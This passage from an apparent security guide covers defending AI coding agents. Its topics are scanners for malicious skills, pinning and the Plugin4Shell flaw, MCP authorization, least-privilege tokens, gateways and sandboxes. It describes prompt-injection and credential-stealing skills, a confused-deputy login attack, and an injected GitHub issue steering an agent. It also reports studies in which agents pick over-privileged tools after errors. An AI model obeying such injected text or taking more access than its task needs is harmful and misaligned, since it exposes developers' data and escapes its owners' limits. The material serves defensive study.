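Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes several kinds of scanner. Rule-based scanners search a skill's text and code for known patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a file. They are fast and give the same answer every time, but a match doesn't show why the command is there. Model-based scanners use a language model to judge whether the skill's readable files look malicious. The model can take the skill's purpose into account, but its answer may vary between runs.

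A third kind installs the skill in a sandbox, has an agent use it and records what happens. According to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), SandyClaw, a commercial product from Permiso Security, records the model's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It also decrypts the skill's network traffic to look for stolen data.

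Static scanners, which read files without running them, need the fewest resources. In a 2026 test, most of them missed malicious skills that researchers had disguised.

Some registries publish scan results. The skills.sh page for one plugin, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *steedos-plugin* (2026), shows a medium-risk warning dated 25 April 2026, partly because the plugin installs npm packages at startup and runs code from them. The warning is useful, but this behavior may be intended, so someone still has to decide whether the team can accept it.

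### How MalSkillBench tested scanners

To compare scanners, researchers need skills that they know to be malicious. *MalSkillBench* combines its 703 skills from ClawHub with 27 from scanners' own test suites and 3,214 that a language model generated by adding known attacks to copies of legitimate skills. The generated set covers 108 combinations of where the attack is placed, what it does and how it is inserted. The researchers verified each generated skill as follows:

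1. They installed it in an isolated container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and made a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose.
2. They recorded the network connections, file accesses and processes that followed, along with the agent's answer.
3. They searched these records for a sign of the intended attack, such as a connection to a particular domain. A second language model also judged whether the attack had occurred. Either kind of evidence was enough.
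4. If both checks failed, the generator received an explanation and tried again, up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidate skills, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks written only as instructions. For instruction-only attacks, the judge also passed a skill if the agent recognised the injection and refused it, so "verified" doesn't always mean the attack worked. Two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills by hand and agreed that all were malicious.

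The harmless set consists of the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The researchers treated these skills as harmless because they had passed the site's screening, so a few of the flags counted as false alarms could be correct. The table shows six of the 12 scanner configurations the researchers tested.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
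|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

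The scanners that used a model found far more attacks, but they also flagged many ordinary skills, which often install helper programs, run shell commands or ask for access tokens. Most scanners did worse when the attack was only in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those only in instructions, while Cisco's rules detected 46.9% and 18.7%. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector also "collapses" on instruction-only attacks, but in the detailed results Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of them.

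VirusTotal did much better on just the real skills that attackers had published, detecting 87.9% of them. Most of these delivered conventional malware, and VirusTotal detected 99.3% of that group. It caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. VirusTotal also almost never flagged a harmless skill, so an antivirus check is worth running. But a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is free of attacks written in plain English.

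### Why other scanners see half a skill

The researchers also tried 11 tools built for other purposes. These included package scanners, which look for dangerous code and suspicious dependencies, and injection detectors, which look for text meant to take control of a model. Tools of both kinds either missed most malicious skills or flagged nearly everything. Datadog's package scanner GuardDog detected 15.4% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 49 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget detected 97.3% but also flagged 3,587 harmless skills. Among the injection detectors, Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 12.9% with six false alarms, and DataSentinel detected 99.7% with 3,979 false alarms.

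The researchers paired tools of the two kinds and counted a skill as suspicious if either tool flagged it. Several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

Neither kind of tool checks whether the code fits the instructions. A script that uploads files is normal in a backup skill but alarming in a calculator. The package scanner detects the upload but doesn't take the skill's purpose into account, and the injection detector may find nothing wrong with the text. *MalSkillBench* concludes that the useful question is whether the advertised task justifies the access and actions the skill asks for. A human reviewer can ask the same question about the database skill, which needs to read the schema and write migration files but has no obvious reason to read an SSH key.

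### Rules first, then a model

Sending every file to a model is slow and expensive, so some scanners use rules to choose what the model reads. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that first searches a skill for 530 patterns. Files with no match pass immediately. For other files, the scanner sends the model only the matching passages, with about 500 characters on either side. It then blocks the skill, holds it for human review, shows a warning or allows it, depending on the model's verdict and confidence.

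Yang and colleagues tested SkillGate on 1,500 real skills, which they assumed were harmless, and 150 malicious ones written for the benchmark. The rules alone detected 90% of the malicious skills but also flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. Adding the model reduced detection to 76.9% and false alarms to 1.13%. About two-thirds of the files never reached the model, and the average check took 0.8 seconds. Giving the model every file in full raised detection only slightly, to 80.4%, and raised false alarms to 1.76%.

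These results are averages of three runs, in which the number of false alarms ranged from 7 to 24. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about SkillGate. But its rules are public, so an attacker could check a skill against them before publishing it.

Cisco's scanner shows how much such results depend on settings and test data. Using the same language model in both studies, it detected 92.7% of malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* but 18% in the SkillGate study, where its false-alarm rate was only 0.73%. The detection rates differ partly because the SkillGate study counted only findings the scanner graded as critical. A team choosing a scanner should therefore test it on skills the team already uses, at the severity threshold it plans to apply.

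### Trial runs

Running a skill before approving it can reveal data theft that isn't apparent from reading its files. SkillDetonate, a research tool described in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), runs a skill with an ordinary coding agent inside a container. When something tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the tool supplies a unique marker in place of the contents. It tracks the marked data through files, programs and the model's context, and raises an alarm if the data is sent to an address outside a trusted list. It also raises an alarm if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instruction files during the run, the agent follows those too.

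SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of 450 malicious test skills and wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless ones (2%). When it did not follow the marked data, the false-alarm rate rose to 16%, because many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or open a network connection without sending the file anywhere.

SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of the real malicious skills it was tested on. These came from *MalSkillBench*'s ClawHub collection, but the researchers left out 81 of the 703 because they could not reproduce the attacks in a Linux container. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

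Most misses occurred because the test agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. In other cases, the skill needed an API key that the testers hadn't supplied, or contacted a server that had gone offline. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. A developer's agent might follow an instruction that the test agent declined, so a run without an alarm doesn't show that the skill is safe. Reviewers should read what the test agent declined to do, and ideally test with the same model and harness that their developers use.

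A trial run took 153 seconds on average. At that speed, one machine would need almost 18 days for 10,000 skills, compared with a little over two hours for SkillGate. Large studies, including the one by Liu, Chen and colleagues, have therefore tended to run only skills that a static scan had found suspicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) instead ran every skill in its sample. A team that receives a few requests a week can also run every skill, so that those with attacks the static scanner misses still get a trial run.

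### What an alarm means

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common malicious skills are. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged skills that are actually malicious is

*p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

In Snyk's scan of mostly ClawHub skills, 1.9% were confirmed malicious. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include 190 malicious ones. Based on its detection and false-alarm rates, SkillGate would flag 146 of those and 111 of the 9,810 harmless skills, so 57% of the flagged skills would be malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that only 0.16% of skills in two directories were malicious. At that rate, SkillGate would flag 12 malicious skills and 113 harmless ones out of 10,000, so only about one in ten flagged skills would be malicious.

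The table repeats the calculation for other scanners. For SkillDetonate, it uses the 87.3% detection rate on real skills.

| Scanner | Flagged if 1.9% are malicious | Malicious among them | Flagged if 0.16% are malicious | Malicious among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 2,485 | 187 | 2,355 | 16 |
| SkillDetonate | 362 | 166 | 214 | 14 |
| SkillGate | 257 | 146 | 125 | 12 |
| VirusTotal | 51 | 41 | 13 | 3 |

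The rates come from tests with different attacks, so the table isn't a ranking. It does show how much review work each alarm rate would create. With Sentry's scanner, a reviewer would have to look at almost a quarter of all skills, which may be manageable for ten requests a month but not for a whole registry.

If 1.9% of skills are malicious, 44 of the 9,743 skills that SkillGate didn't flag would be malicious. A clean result would therefore reduce the chance that a skill is malicious from 1.9% to about 0.45%. That is a real improvement, but it's a weak basis for giving the skill a production password.

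### What a hash guarantees

After approving the database skill, the team has to make sure its agents run the files it reviewed. Git, which most of these projects use, identifies each commit (a saved snapshot of the repository) by a hash, usually written as 40 characters. If a marketplace or configuration file pins the skill to the reviewed commit's hash, the author's later changes have no effect until someone approves a new hash.

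This protects against the rug pull. Air Security, a company that sells a marketplace and a filter for agent extensions, says that a test plugin it published reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) cites this as evidence that a rug pull can work even after a plugin has passed review. Air also reports finding 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and says these skills reached 134,000 agents. Both totals are the company's own. In either kind of attack, the author's good record would not have protected users who relied on it.

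A hash of a skill's folder doesn't cover instructions that the skill fetches from a web page, or an npm package that its script installs at the latest version. A reviewer therefore has to find every external address and unpinned dependency, then copy the material into the reviewed folder, pin it separately or reject the skill.

Files can also change on the developer's machine. *Cloak and Detonate* recommends recording a hash of the whole skill folder when scanning it and checking that hash before every run. This would break skills that update themselves, but a team that wants to review every version may see that as an advantage.

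### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, Air disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI hadn't been enforcing plugin pins properly, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the pinned commit from git but never checked what they received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make git deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

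The attack needed no click from the user. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agent fetched the plugin again and could receive the attacker's code. Anyone who already had the plugin was exposed, including people who had chosen a reviewed and pinned version.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot only if the plugin's repository was on a host that allowed a kind of misleading branch name. Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow these names, but GitHub rejects them. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this restriction in its reply, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Air therefore overstated the risk for those three products when it said that anyone who installs marketplace plugins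 in a major coding agent is exposed. Gemini CLI had a related flaw in a different step of the download.

| Product | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring the product and recommends Antigravity |

The fix is a short check after the agent fetches the code. The agent compares the commit it actually has with the pinned one and stops if they differ. A marketplace can't do this for the agent, because the mistake happens on the developer's machine. Air found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Help Net Security doesn't report any attack on real users.

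Until a fix is available, a team can limit plugin installs to repositories that it controls or that are on a host with GitHub's restriction. It can also check that the installed commit matches the pin. For Gemini CLI, the team needs to install only from repositories it controls, because the flaw there works differently.

### How allowlists identify an extension

Scanning and pinning cover only the extensions that go through them. To stop a developer from installing anything else, an administrator needs an allowlist that neither the developer nor an agent acting with the developer's permissions can edit. Products usually provide this through managed settings, which an organisation distributes to its machines or accounts and which override each user's configuration.

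An allowlist is only as precise as the property it checks.

| Property checked | What a match establishes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The entry has an approved label | Everything the label refers to |
| Command | The harness starts an approved command | The program, if the command downloads its latest version |
| Address | Calls go to an approved server | The server's code, tools and handling of data |
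| Hash | The local files are the ones reviewed | Anything those files download when they run |

A name is the weakest property for an allowlist to match for an MCP server, as the MCPoison flaw in Cursor showed. Matching the command is better, but the rule has to include the arguments, because a rule that allows any command beginning with npx, npm's tool for running packages, allows every package on npm. For a remote server, the address is usually the best property to match, since the team has no files to hash.

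All four main products offered some control of this kind by early 2026, although the details may have changed since:

- Claude Code's managed settings could allow or block MCP servers by name, by exact command or by address, and a block took priority over an approval. A separate setting limited the marketplaces from which users could install plugins.
- Codex could require a server to match an approved name together with its command or address.
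- GitHub Copilot let an organisation restrict its members to servers listed in a registry of its choice. The first version matched them by name or identifier, so a user could get around it by editing the local configuration.
- Cursor let enterprise administrators list the MCP servers that their teams could use.

Skills are harder to control this way because a skill is an ordinary folder. A developer can copy one into a project, or receive it with a cloned repository, without using a marketplace. Marketplace restrictions don't cover skills that arrive like this, so a team also has to review the skill folders in its repositories the way it reviews code.

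Allowing a server also usually allows every tool it offers, unless the administrator filters tools individually.

### Private registries

A private registry is a catalogue of approved extensions that the organisation runs itself. It can hold either links to the original repositories or full copies of the reviewed files. Links are easier to maintain, but the outside author still controls the linked files, and the team depends on the agent to enforce the pin. If the registry keeps copies in a repository that only the team can change, an outside author can't replace them. This would have prevented the Plugin4Shell attack even on an unpatched agent, because the attacker had to control the repository the plugin came from.

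However, security fixes don't arrive automatically either, so someone has to watch the original project, compare each new version with the approved copy and repeat the checks. Comparing versions is usually quicker than a first review because the reviewer can concentrate on the changed lines. A new address, script, hook or dependency deserves particular attention.

### Who reviews, and when approval lapses

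The best reviewers for the database skill are someone who knows how the team runs migrations and someone who can read the scripts for security problems. The first can tell whether each step belongs in the task, which is the hardest thing to check with a scanner. The developer who asked for the skill shouldn't be the only person to approve it. The approval should record the hash, the scan results, the permitted addresses and the reason the skill needs its access, so that the next reviewer can check whether that reason still holds.

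Approval of local files should lapse whenever their hash changes. Automatic updates from outside the private registry conflict with this rule, because an agent could install a version before anyone has reviewed it. A change of owner is also a reason to review an extension again, even if its files are identical, because the new owner will write the next version.

The team can't hash a remote server's code, but it can set an end date for the approval and review the operator, the address and the granted access again on that date. A shorter period makes sense for a server that can read private code than for one that only returns public documentation. If nobody renews the approval, the administrator should remove the server from the allowlist and revoke its credentials, because a token that remains valid can still give the operator access after the agent stops calling the server.

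## Limiting tools and credentials to the data a task needs

An approved extension can still reach more data than its job requires. The database skill in the vetting example needs to read only one schema, but if the agent runs it with a login that also opens the customer table, the approval doesn't stop the agent from reading customers' addresses. A team therefore has to decide which data an agent may use and enforce each decision through a credential, a setting in the service that holds the data, or a gateway (a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers).

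The table gives example rules for a team that runs an online shop. The team's source code is private, its issue tracker is public, and its agent fixes bugs.

| Data | Read | Write | Owner of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The repository under repair | New branches only; a person merges them | Lead developer |
| Issues | Yes | Comments | Lead developer |
| Staging database | Yes | Yes | Database administrator |
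| Production database, without customer records | Yes | No | Database administrator |
| Customer records | No | No | Privacy officer |
| Secrets, such as keys and passwords | No | No | Security lead |

The owner decides on exceptions, so a developer who needs one knows whom to ask. Some of the rules depend on facts outside the table. For example, if the team copies production data into its staging database, access to staging also gives access to customer records.

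These permissions can also make a leak possible when combined. An agent that reads public issues and private code and can post comments meets all three conditions for data theft. The team therefore needs a rule about combinations, such as requiring a person to post any comment drafted in a session where the agent has read private code.

### How MCP grants access

MCP's rules for remote servers use the OAuth login standard. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

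1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply should name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client finds the authorization server, which issues tokens for that MCP server, and opens its login page in the user's browser.
3. The user logs in and approves the access.
4. The client receives a token and attaches it to every later request.

If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses again and lists the missing scopes. The client can then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones. This lets an agent start with read access and gain write access only when a task needs it. But the procedure only adds permissions, so an agent that gains write access for one task keeps it until the token expires or someone revokes it.

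If a server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a general-purpose client does this because it doesn't know enough about the service to choose. The list should contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, and the guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. A reviewer can check this list before approving a server.

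Each token works with one server. The client has to name the server when it requests the token, and the server has to reject any token issued for a different server. A server also must not pass the client's token on to another service (token passthrough). If it did, a thief who stole the token from one service could use it at the others, and the services' logs might show the wrong source for a request. A server that needs data from another service should obtain a separate token for that service.

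Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July revision of the protocol as hardening authorization. Under the revised rules, a client records which authorization server it will use and compares it with the sender named in the reply. This keeps a client that uses many authorization servers from sending one server's login code to another that an attacker controls. The check depends on honest servers naming themselves in their replies, which the specification recommends but does not yet require.

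Authorization remains optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some of the servers that Padilla scanned had none. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output shouldn't use OAuth. They take their credentials from environment settings on the developer's machine, so MCP doesn't narrow a token that the developer has made too broad. For remote servers, MCP now has a stable extension that lets an organisation grant access centrally through the system that manages its employees' logins.

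### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access and uses it on behalf of someone who doesn't. Suppose a developer called Maya uses an MCP server that connects agents to a file-storage service. The server identifies itself to the storage service with one fixed ID, whichever agent is calling, and lets new client programs register themselves. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

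1. Maya approves the server's access to her files. The storage service puts a cookie in her browser to remember her approval.
2. The attacker registers a client program with the MCP server and sends Maya a link that starts a login for it.
3. Maya follows the link. The storage service recognises the server's ID and the cookie, and skips its approval page.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's program, which exchanges the code for a token and can then reach Maya's files.

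The storage service behaved correctly, because Maya had approved the MCP server. She had never approved the attacker's program, but only the MCP server could distinguish between the two. The guidance therefore requires such a server to show its own approval page for each new client before it contacts the storage service. The page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the token.

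An agent that obeys an injected comment is also a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. In the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server, a stranger used an issue to direct an agent that held a developer's token. The token gave the agent access to more repositories than the task required. Another approval page wouldn't have helped, since the developer had already approved the agent.

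### Tokens for one repository and one agent

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares the access an agent gets with the access its task needs. With an older type of GitHub token that covers all of a user's repositories, GitHub's MCP server gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs two of them, both read-only. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can restrict the agent to reading that one repository.

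The next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. A developer who has to create a new token for each task will be tempted to create one that covers everything. A GitHub App, which is an integration with its own identity on GitHub, can automate this by obtaining tokens that are limited to specific repositories and operations and expire after an hour.

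A token that expires quickly is useful to a thief only for a short time. Quick expiry does little against an agent that is already following an attacker's instructions, because copying a repository takes seconds. In that case, restricting the token to one repository matters more.

An agent can act with the developer's delegated access or with an identity of its own. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that recommends giving each agent its own identity with a specific scope. The team can then give the agent less access than any of its developers has, and can revoke the agent's access without locking out a developer. The agent's actions also appear under its own name in the logs, which helps an investigator tell whether the agent or the developer deleted a branch. The team would lose much of this benefit if all its agents shared one identity.

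### Rules in the database

Databases have limited what people and programs can access for decades. An administrator can create a role (a database login with its own permissions) that allows the agent only to read certain tables. If the model writes a command to delete rows, the database rejects it, whatever instructions the model has read. This is safer than a read-only option in the MCP server because the role's limits still apply if the server has a flaw or the agent uses the same login to connect another way.

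For the online shop, the role could read the product and order tables in production but not the customer table. Where one table mixes permitted and forbidden data, the PostgreSQL database can restrict a role to certain columns or apply row-level rules that filter every query. With such a row-level rule, an agent investigating a bug in test orders would see only the orders of test accounts.

In PostgreSQL, the owner of a table normally bypasses its row-level rules, so the agent shouldn't connect as the owner. Views and functions may run with their creator's permissions and expose data that the agent's role can't read directly. Row-level rules also have to identify the agent by its login, because the model writes the queries and can use them to change many other session settings.

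A read-only role prevents an agent from changing data but doesn't keep the data private. Whatever the role can read may enter the model's context, and the agent can then send it out through any channel it has.

### Filtering tools at a gateway

A gateway can apply one set of rules to many MCP servers. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes one built as a proxy. An administrator tags each tool with a category, such as payments or analytics, and a policy file lists the categories each role may use. Every agent has a signed token that states its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only the permitted ones. It checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, because injected text could supply the name of a tool that was never on the list.

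In May 2026 Uppala reported a comparison of this proxy with rules written in a prompt, using 200 adversarial tasks. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No rules | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
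|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The prompt named every permitted tool and prohibited all others, so vague wording didn't cause these failures. But Uppala forced the models to call a tool each time, so they couldn't decline. A separate test, which let the models call no tool, included 100 requests that an agent couldn't fulfil with its permitted tools. With the rules only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. These requests differed from the adversarial ones, and some of the calls may have been to permitted tools that didn't fit the request. Still, the 11.5% rate probably overstates how often Haiku would break the rules in ordinary use. All three models are small, so the rates are weak evidence of how current flagship models would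 behave.

The proxy's result of zero doesn't depend on the model, because the proxy leaves forbidden tools off the list and refuses any call to them. The protection covers only what the policy describes. If an administrator tags a payments tool as analytics, the analytics agent gets it. The proxy also grants access by tool, so a permitted query tool can still read any table that its database login opens. Uppala leaves out of scope attackers who steal the key that signs the agents' tokens or tamper with the tool registry, as well as agents that pass work to another agent with wider permissions.

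A coding agent may also be able to bypass a gateway through its terminal. If the developer's machine holds a password for the payments service, the agent may be able to contact the service directly. Credentials for services behind a gateway should therefore be stored in the gateway, where the agent can't access them.

Uppala measured a typical delay of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The proxy never blocked a permitted call in 140 permitted requests, but the shorter list of tools had mixed effects on ordinary work. Compared with no rules, Llama's success rate rose from 73.6% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%.

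### Choosing the stronger tool

A policy may permit several tools for the same job. To correct the manager listed for an employee in a staff directory, an agent might use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database. Yang, Bu and colleagues (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026) tested how often models choose the more powerful tool when they don't need it. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases.

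Each of the study's 544 simulated scenarios had three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent had up to five turns. A scenario counted against the model if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

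Errors were the main reason agents chose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. The rate of choosing powerful tools fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. This may be because a request such as correcting a staff record is harmless whichever tool the agent uses.

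The exact rates depend on the set-up. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They retested four of the six models that had exceeded 30%, and two now fell below 30%. Llama dropped from 55.9% to 12.9%, and it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The finding that six of eleven models exceeded 30% is therefore less solid than the broader finding that many models choose more privileged tools after a failure.

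Parkinson and colleagues then added a label to each tool's description that gave its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. One scenario, in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, illustrates the effect:

- Without labels, the model tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one.
- With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then switched.
- With labels and an instruction to prefer the least access, it retried the first tool, which worked.

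Across all scenarios, labels alone halved this model's rate of premature switching, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of tasks it completed without ever using a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding the instruction raised that share to 51.1%. The benchmark's own measure, premature switching, misses some uses of powerful tools because it excludes switches made after the model has tried every ordinary tool, even though each of those tools would have worked on a second attempt.

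A model can also make few powerful calls because it stops before finishing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9% of the unlabelled scenarios but completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is often what a team would want when an agent works on a production database. A team that can't accept the remaining risk should remove the powerful tool from the session, and labels can then guide the choice among the tools that are left.

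### Limits inside a skill

A gateway monitors calls to MCP servers, but a skill can also direct an agent to read files and run commands on the developer's machine. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for steps in a skill that the user's current request doesn't need. One real skill records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asked only for the chart, the skill also directed the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them out with the report.

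SkillScope treats a sensitive action as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. It applies this test in four stages:

1. It maps the steps in the skill's instructions and scripts, and picks out those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. A language model writes user requests that would lead the agent to each suspicious step.
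3. An agent carries out each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the step and once without it. A model judges whether the request authorised the step and whether the second run still met the user's goal.
4. If the step fails the test, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the agent should take the step only when a request calls for it.

SkillScope examined 68,312 public skills and confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. This rate is far higher than the 0.16% to 0.27% of skills confirmed as malicious in large surveys of public directories and registries, because SkillScope also counts careless design. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The rewritten skills triggered 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions and still completed every legitimate task in the test.

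Useful steps can fail the test in this definition. For example, a database migration can succeed without a backup, so a skill that makes one first could fail, even though most database administrators would want the backup. A team should therefore have the skill's reviewer judge each finding.

SkillScope's protection is also weaker than a database role's, because it often writes its limits into SKILL.md as conditions and the model decides whether the user's request meets them. A model that misreads the request or follows an injected instruction can still take a restricted action. In the test, SkillScope left more than a tenth of the over-privileged actions in place, so a skill that handles valuable data still needs narrow credentials.

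### When nobody can write the policy in advance

The main objection to all these controls is that a team can't know what an agent will need. A bug in the checkout page may originate in another repository or in one unusual production record. Rules that are too broad offer little protection, but if they are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask, and people may approve broad access just to get on with their work. Past experience supports the objection. In a 2022 study cited by Parkinson and colleagues, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, even though such workflows are far more predictable than agents.

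Software can work out the access policy for each task. Progent, a research system, narrows an agent's permissions automatically and needs approval to expand them. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Conseca generates a policy for each task, and MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions and enforces the part that the task requires. These systems save people from writing every rule, but the access they estimate for a task may be too narrow or too broad. Parkinson and colleagues cite work on ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, for this limitation.

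The objection applies less to prohibitions than to exact permissions. The online shop can't predict which files a bug fix will touch, but it can say in advance that no bug fix requires an agent to delete a repository or read customers' addresses. It can permanently block both actions, otherwise start with narrow access, and use the log of refused requests to decide what access to add.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 proposal, builds on the same division. An agent starts with a small amount of access and can temporarily get more, within limits its owner sets. Some combinations are always forbidden, such as having untrusted input, private data and an outgoing channel in one session. The session records what the agent has read, so once the agent has read private data, giving up access to that data doesn't make it safe for the agent to publish.

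Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time. If *k* of the *n* parts of a forbidden combination are already present in the session, the cost per minute is

1 / (1 − *k*/*n*) × Σ *h·w*

The sum covers each piece of borrowed access. The weight *w* could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. Suppose an agent has read public issues, which is one of the three forbidden parts. Borrowing read access to a public repository's code then uses 1.5 units of the budget a minute. Adding write access opens an outgoing channel, the second part, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent cannot add the third part, however large its budget is.

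The agent sees these prices and can return access early. In the proposal's example of a build repair, an agent that reads first and then holds write access for six minutes spends 93 units, while one that holds both read and write access for 20 minutes spends 240. In a second example, an injected instruction leads an agent to request one private repository after another. The agent obtains eight before the budget runs out, but the system refuses to let it publish them.

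Both examples come from a simulation with values chosen for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that the system works with real agents. The October experiment with labelled tools tested one part of the idea, that models will use less access if they can see its price. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools, which suggests that most of the restriction would come from the enforced limits. Those limits can also block legitimate work. For example, a developer who wants to move private code into a public repository would need an exception from the owner.

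The guarantees hold only if the component that issues access is the agent's only source of it. That condition is hard to meet on a developer's machine, where an SSH key in the home folder, for example, gives the agent access that the issuer never granted and can't withdraw.

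## Sandboxes, network limits and approvals

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. For example, it can stop an agent's commands from reading an SSH key in the home folder, which no token policy covers. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold regardless of what the model has read. However, they apply only to programs inside the sandbox, and coding agents start several programs outside it.

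### Which files a command can reach

Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic says is off by default, covers the shell commands that the model runs and the processes they start. Once a developer turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. By default, they can still read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block.

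The developer can block individual files or turn on a setting that blocks reads from the home folder and other places that hold user files. A read rule in the sandbox settings doesn't apply to Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox. A permission rule that denies reading applies to both that tool and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration.

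Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can then write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access. Teams can add their own limits in a permission profile, a named set of file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample profile that allows reading only the project and the folders that common tools need. *Permissions* also shows how to block every environment file, which often holds passwords, in an otherwise writable project.

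The agent's settings need protection too, because a command that can edit them can add a hook or a malicious server, as in the attack that Forever Security reproduced. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from writing to its settings, skills and hooks, even inside the project, and developers can't exempt individual files. Codex makes its settings folder and the project's git folder read-only.

These limits can fail without anyone noticing. If a missing package keeps Claude Code's sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the team has changed a setting. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits. Claude Code may also offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, but a team can turn this off.

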